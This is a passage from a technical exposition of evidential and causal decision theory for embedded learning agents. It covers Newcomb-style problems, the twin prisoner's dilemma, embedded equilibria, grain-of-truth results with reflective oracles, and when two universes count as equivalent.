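| Pet the kitten | 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 | 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 |
| Don't pet it | −0.2 × 10 = −2 | −0.5 × 10 = −5 |

Causal theory recommends petting the kitten, which seems right because refusing would not cure anyone. Under the same two formulas, the evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and the causal agent takes both.

Evidential theory has two versions when an agent makes several decisions in a row. An *action-evidential* agent conditions only on its next action, and a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on everything it plans to do. Suppose the agent may meet a kitten later, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent concludes from its plan not to pet a kitten that it is probably healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion about its health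 until a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal theory has only one version, because intervening on the whole policy gives the same predictions as intervening on the next action.

They also give two sequential versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, since it will take one box anyway. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The fine then outweighs the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, so the agent takes one and ends up with $700,000.

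In the other version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. An evidential agent that has to look therefore does badly, although a policy of taking one box would have earned it the million.

### Beliefs about universes

Meulemans and colleagues build a learning agent on the action-evidential theory. A universe λ gives a probability to every history. The probability of an action given the history so far is the agent part of λ, and the probability of an observation given the history and the action is the environment part. The agent doesn't know which universe it lives in, so it gives each one a weight w(λ) and predicts with the mixture

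$$\rho(h)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h).$$

The agent updates the weights of its mixture by Bayes' rule after each action and each observation. The agent part of the mixture is its *self-model*. An *embedded Bayes-optimal agent* ignores the self-model when choosing actions. It treats the environment part, ρ(o | h, a), as its environment and follows the best policy for it, called its *embedded best response*.

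Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, this agent updates on its own actions. In the Newcomb bandit, suppose it gives equal weight to a universe where it takes one box and finds 10 and a universe where it takes both and gets 5. Taking one box would mean it is in the first universe, and taking both would mean it is in the second, so it predicts 10 for one box and 5 for both. An ordinary Bayesian agent would keep its beliefs about the box separate from its beliefs about itself. If it thought the box was equally likely to be full or empty, it would predict 5 for one box and 10 for both.

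Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs *coupled* if the weight of a universe differs from the product of the weights of its agent part and its environment part. They prove that if beliefs are uncoupled and no universe rules out any action, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

They argue that coupled beliefs are reasonable because similar agents are common. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, and agents that face similar tasks may arrive at similar solutions. A universe with two copies of one agent also has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses favours copies.

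### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the agent isn't sure that its opponent is a copy. It gives probability α to a copy and 1 − α to an unrelated player, and it thinks that an unrelated player cooperates with probability c. It also expects itself to cooperate with probability c, since it knows no more about its own policy. If it cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)c. If it defects, that probability is (1 − α)c. The expected rewards are

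$$\text{cooperate: }2\alpha+2(1-\alpha)c,\qquad\text{defect: }1+2(1-\alpha)c.$$

Cooperating is better when α is above 1/2, whatever the value of c.

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which two such agents, with the same prior, care only about the reward of the current round. The agents really are copies, but they have to infer this from play. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly chosen policy defects for k rounds against an opponent who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

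$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose α is 0.3, $m_1$ is 0.5 and $m_2$ is 0.3. The probability of a copy is 0.30 in the first round, 0.46 in the second and 0.59 in the third. The agents defect twice and then cooperate forever, because each matching round makes it less likely that the matches are a coincidence.

If the prior is too weak, the agents never cooperate. For example, if a tenth of the prior weight is on policies that always defect against a defector, agents with α below 1/11 defect forever.

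The agent can also be wrong to believe that its opponent is a copy of itself. If the opponent always defects, the agent in this example cooperates in the third round and gets 0 instead of 1. It then sees that the two have acted differently, which rules out a copy, so it defects from then on. The mistake therefore lowers its total by one point.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would defect, because the twin chooses separately and defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does. According to Everitt and colleagues, the usual argument is that an action under the agent's direct control should not change its beliefs about things the action doesn't cause. They also give the evidential reply that taking an action is informative if the action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, whether or not it causes anything.

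Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential theory. It gives agents ways to cooperate that causal agents don't have, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. They also prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well, on average, as the uncoupled version of the same beliefs.

The result about prediction doesn't refute the causal theorist's position. It averages over universes using the agent's own coupled prior, so it shows only that coupled beliefs do well if they are right. A causal theorist can also accept every prediction and still reject the agent's choice. In the toxoplasmosis problem, both sides agree that people who pet kittens are more often infected. An embedded agent with those beliefs would refuse to pet the kitten, which the causal theorist would reject.

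The argument from cooperation is stronger as advice to a designer. Someone who builds two copies of an agent and wants them to do well against each other should prefer copies that get 2 to copies that get 1. But Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian agent will also cooperate, without using the evidential theory, if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its action. This agent falsely believes that cooperating *causes* its opponent to cooperate, but it makes the same predictions and earns the same rewards as an evidential agent.

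### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays an embedded best response to its own beliefs, which give the right probability to every history that can occur. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also evaluate deviations using the same distribution over the universes that the situation allows, such as those in which all players are copies.

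Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if a defector's twin also defects under the shared distribution. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under a shared distribution in which the other players don't react to deviations.

The main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games. For any ε, there is a round after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their predictions may be off by ε in total variation distance. The theorem assumes that:

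- every agent sees all past actions and knows its own reward function;
- every agent's mixture gives some weight to the true universe, the *grain of truth*;
- every agent's mixture gives every history some probability, the *grain of uncertainty*;
- every agent plays an exact embedded best response, which means planning over an infinite future.

The grain of uncertainty keeps the predictions for every action defined. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this condition. The grain of truth makes the predictions converge. If the true universe has a weight of 1/1000, for example, the expected prediction error over the whole future, measured as relative entropy, is at most about 10 bits.

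If all the agents also start with the same mixture, their behaviour comes close to an embedded equilibrium. If they receive private observations, they reach only a subjective equilibrium in which their histories may be correlated.

A subjective equilibrium can be very bad. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn their rewards, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent that is sure any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic never changes, so it never sees evidence against that belief.

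Agents that plan only a few steps ahead and then trust their self-model must meet a further condition, called *sensibly off-policy*. The agent expects to lose some reward by following its self-model instead of the best policy. This expected loss must not be much greater after an arbitrary action than after an action the self-model would take. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first loss can be at most about 1.11 times the second. Nobody has shown that a broad class of models meets the condition, and Meulemans and colleagues show that mixtures over all computable universes with a simplicity prior fail it. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes doesn't need the condition.

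### Getting the true universe into the mixture

The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its list of hypotheses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so both players' hypotheses include the truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the hypotheses, the best response is no longer among them. Adding that response changes the other player's beliefs, which changes its best response, and so on.

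The same thing happens with much larger lists of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations with a single universal mixture. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, not by sampling from its own predictions. Like AIXI, it is therefore harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them can be the universe it lives in.

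A *reflective oracle* solves the problem by answering queries about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program can query whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must return yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may return a random answer.

The random answers prevent contradictions. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), the paper that introduced the idea, starts from the liar's paradox of a program that returns 0 if it returns 1 and otherwise returns 1. Leike and colleagues consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

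1. If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always say yes, so q is 1 and the program never outputs 1. This is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must always say no, so q is 0 and the program always outputs 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and saying yes half the time is consistent.

A predictor that announces odds of 1/2 to a contrarian avoids contradiction in the same way.

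With such an oracle, there is a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Leike and colleagues (2016) prove that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning a program can approximate its answers ever more closely but can't compute how close it has come. The proof that learning agents reach equilibrium took longer. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain that the 2016 paper covered agents that explore by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, and did not fully solve the original problem for ordinary Bayesian players. Their own paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solves it for those players.

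Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to universes and add a second kind of oracle, which answers queries about the mixture's own predictions. A reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, but the new oracle leaves these programs out. With the new oracle, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

Neither kind of program determines a universe until we choose the oracle. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes always, never, or half the time without contradiction. The same program can therefore produce different universes with different reflective oracles.

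### When two universes are the same

Two universes are equivalent if each history has the same probability in both. The definition doesn't range over policies because each universe already includes the agent's behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues define a *canonical joint model* of such a process, the smallest model in which the current state, together with the latest action and observation, determines the next state. This model is unique, so two universes are equivalent exactly when their canonical models match apart from the names of the states.

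The definition does not cover actions of probability zero. Suppose an agent always cooperates and gets 2. In one universe its opponent is a copy of it, and in another the opponent cooperates whatever the agent does. The history "cooperate, 2" has probability 1 in both, so the universes are equivalent. But defecting would earn 1 against the copy and 3 against the other opponent, so cooperating is better only against the copy.

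Meulemans and colleagues use a *conditional completion*, which defines the missing probabilities as limits. Suppose the agent defects with a small probability ε.

| History | Opponent is a copy | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, 2 | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |
| Defect, 1 | ε | 0 |
| Defect, 3 | 0 | ε |

As ε shrinks to zero, both columns approach the same universe. The reward for defecting stays at 1 in the first column and 3 in the second, so the universe has at least two completions. (Strictly, every history needs a nonzero probability, but adding terms of size ε² doesn't change the limits.) The agent's beliefs about defecting come from the completion and can't be corrected using any record of its behaviour.

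A policy that gives every action positive probability may still not distinguish two environments. For example, a policy that chooses actions by tossing a coin has equivalent universes in the Newcomb bandit and on the coin-flip machine, although every other policy earns different average rewards from the two.

Agents with equivalent universes can also have different beliefs. The agent that was unsure whether it was a one-boxer or a two-boxer has a mixture in which "one box, 10" and "two boxes, 5" each have probability 1/2. An agent that knows it is tossing a coin on the fixed machine has exactly the same universe. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such differences in belief matter to agents that explore by drawing a hypothesis at random, because the two agents have different hypotheses to draw from.

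We could require the completions to agree as well, so that both universes give the same probabilities for the next observation after every history and action. But those probabilities define an ordinary environment, so universes that pass this stricter test have environment parts that are equivalent under all policies.
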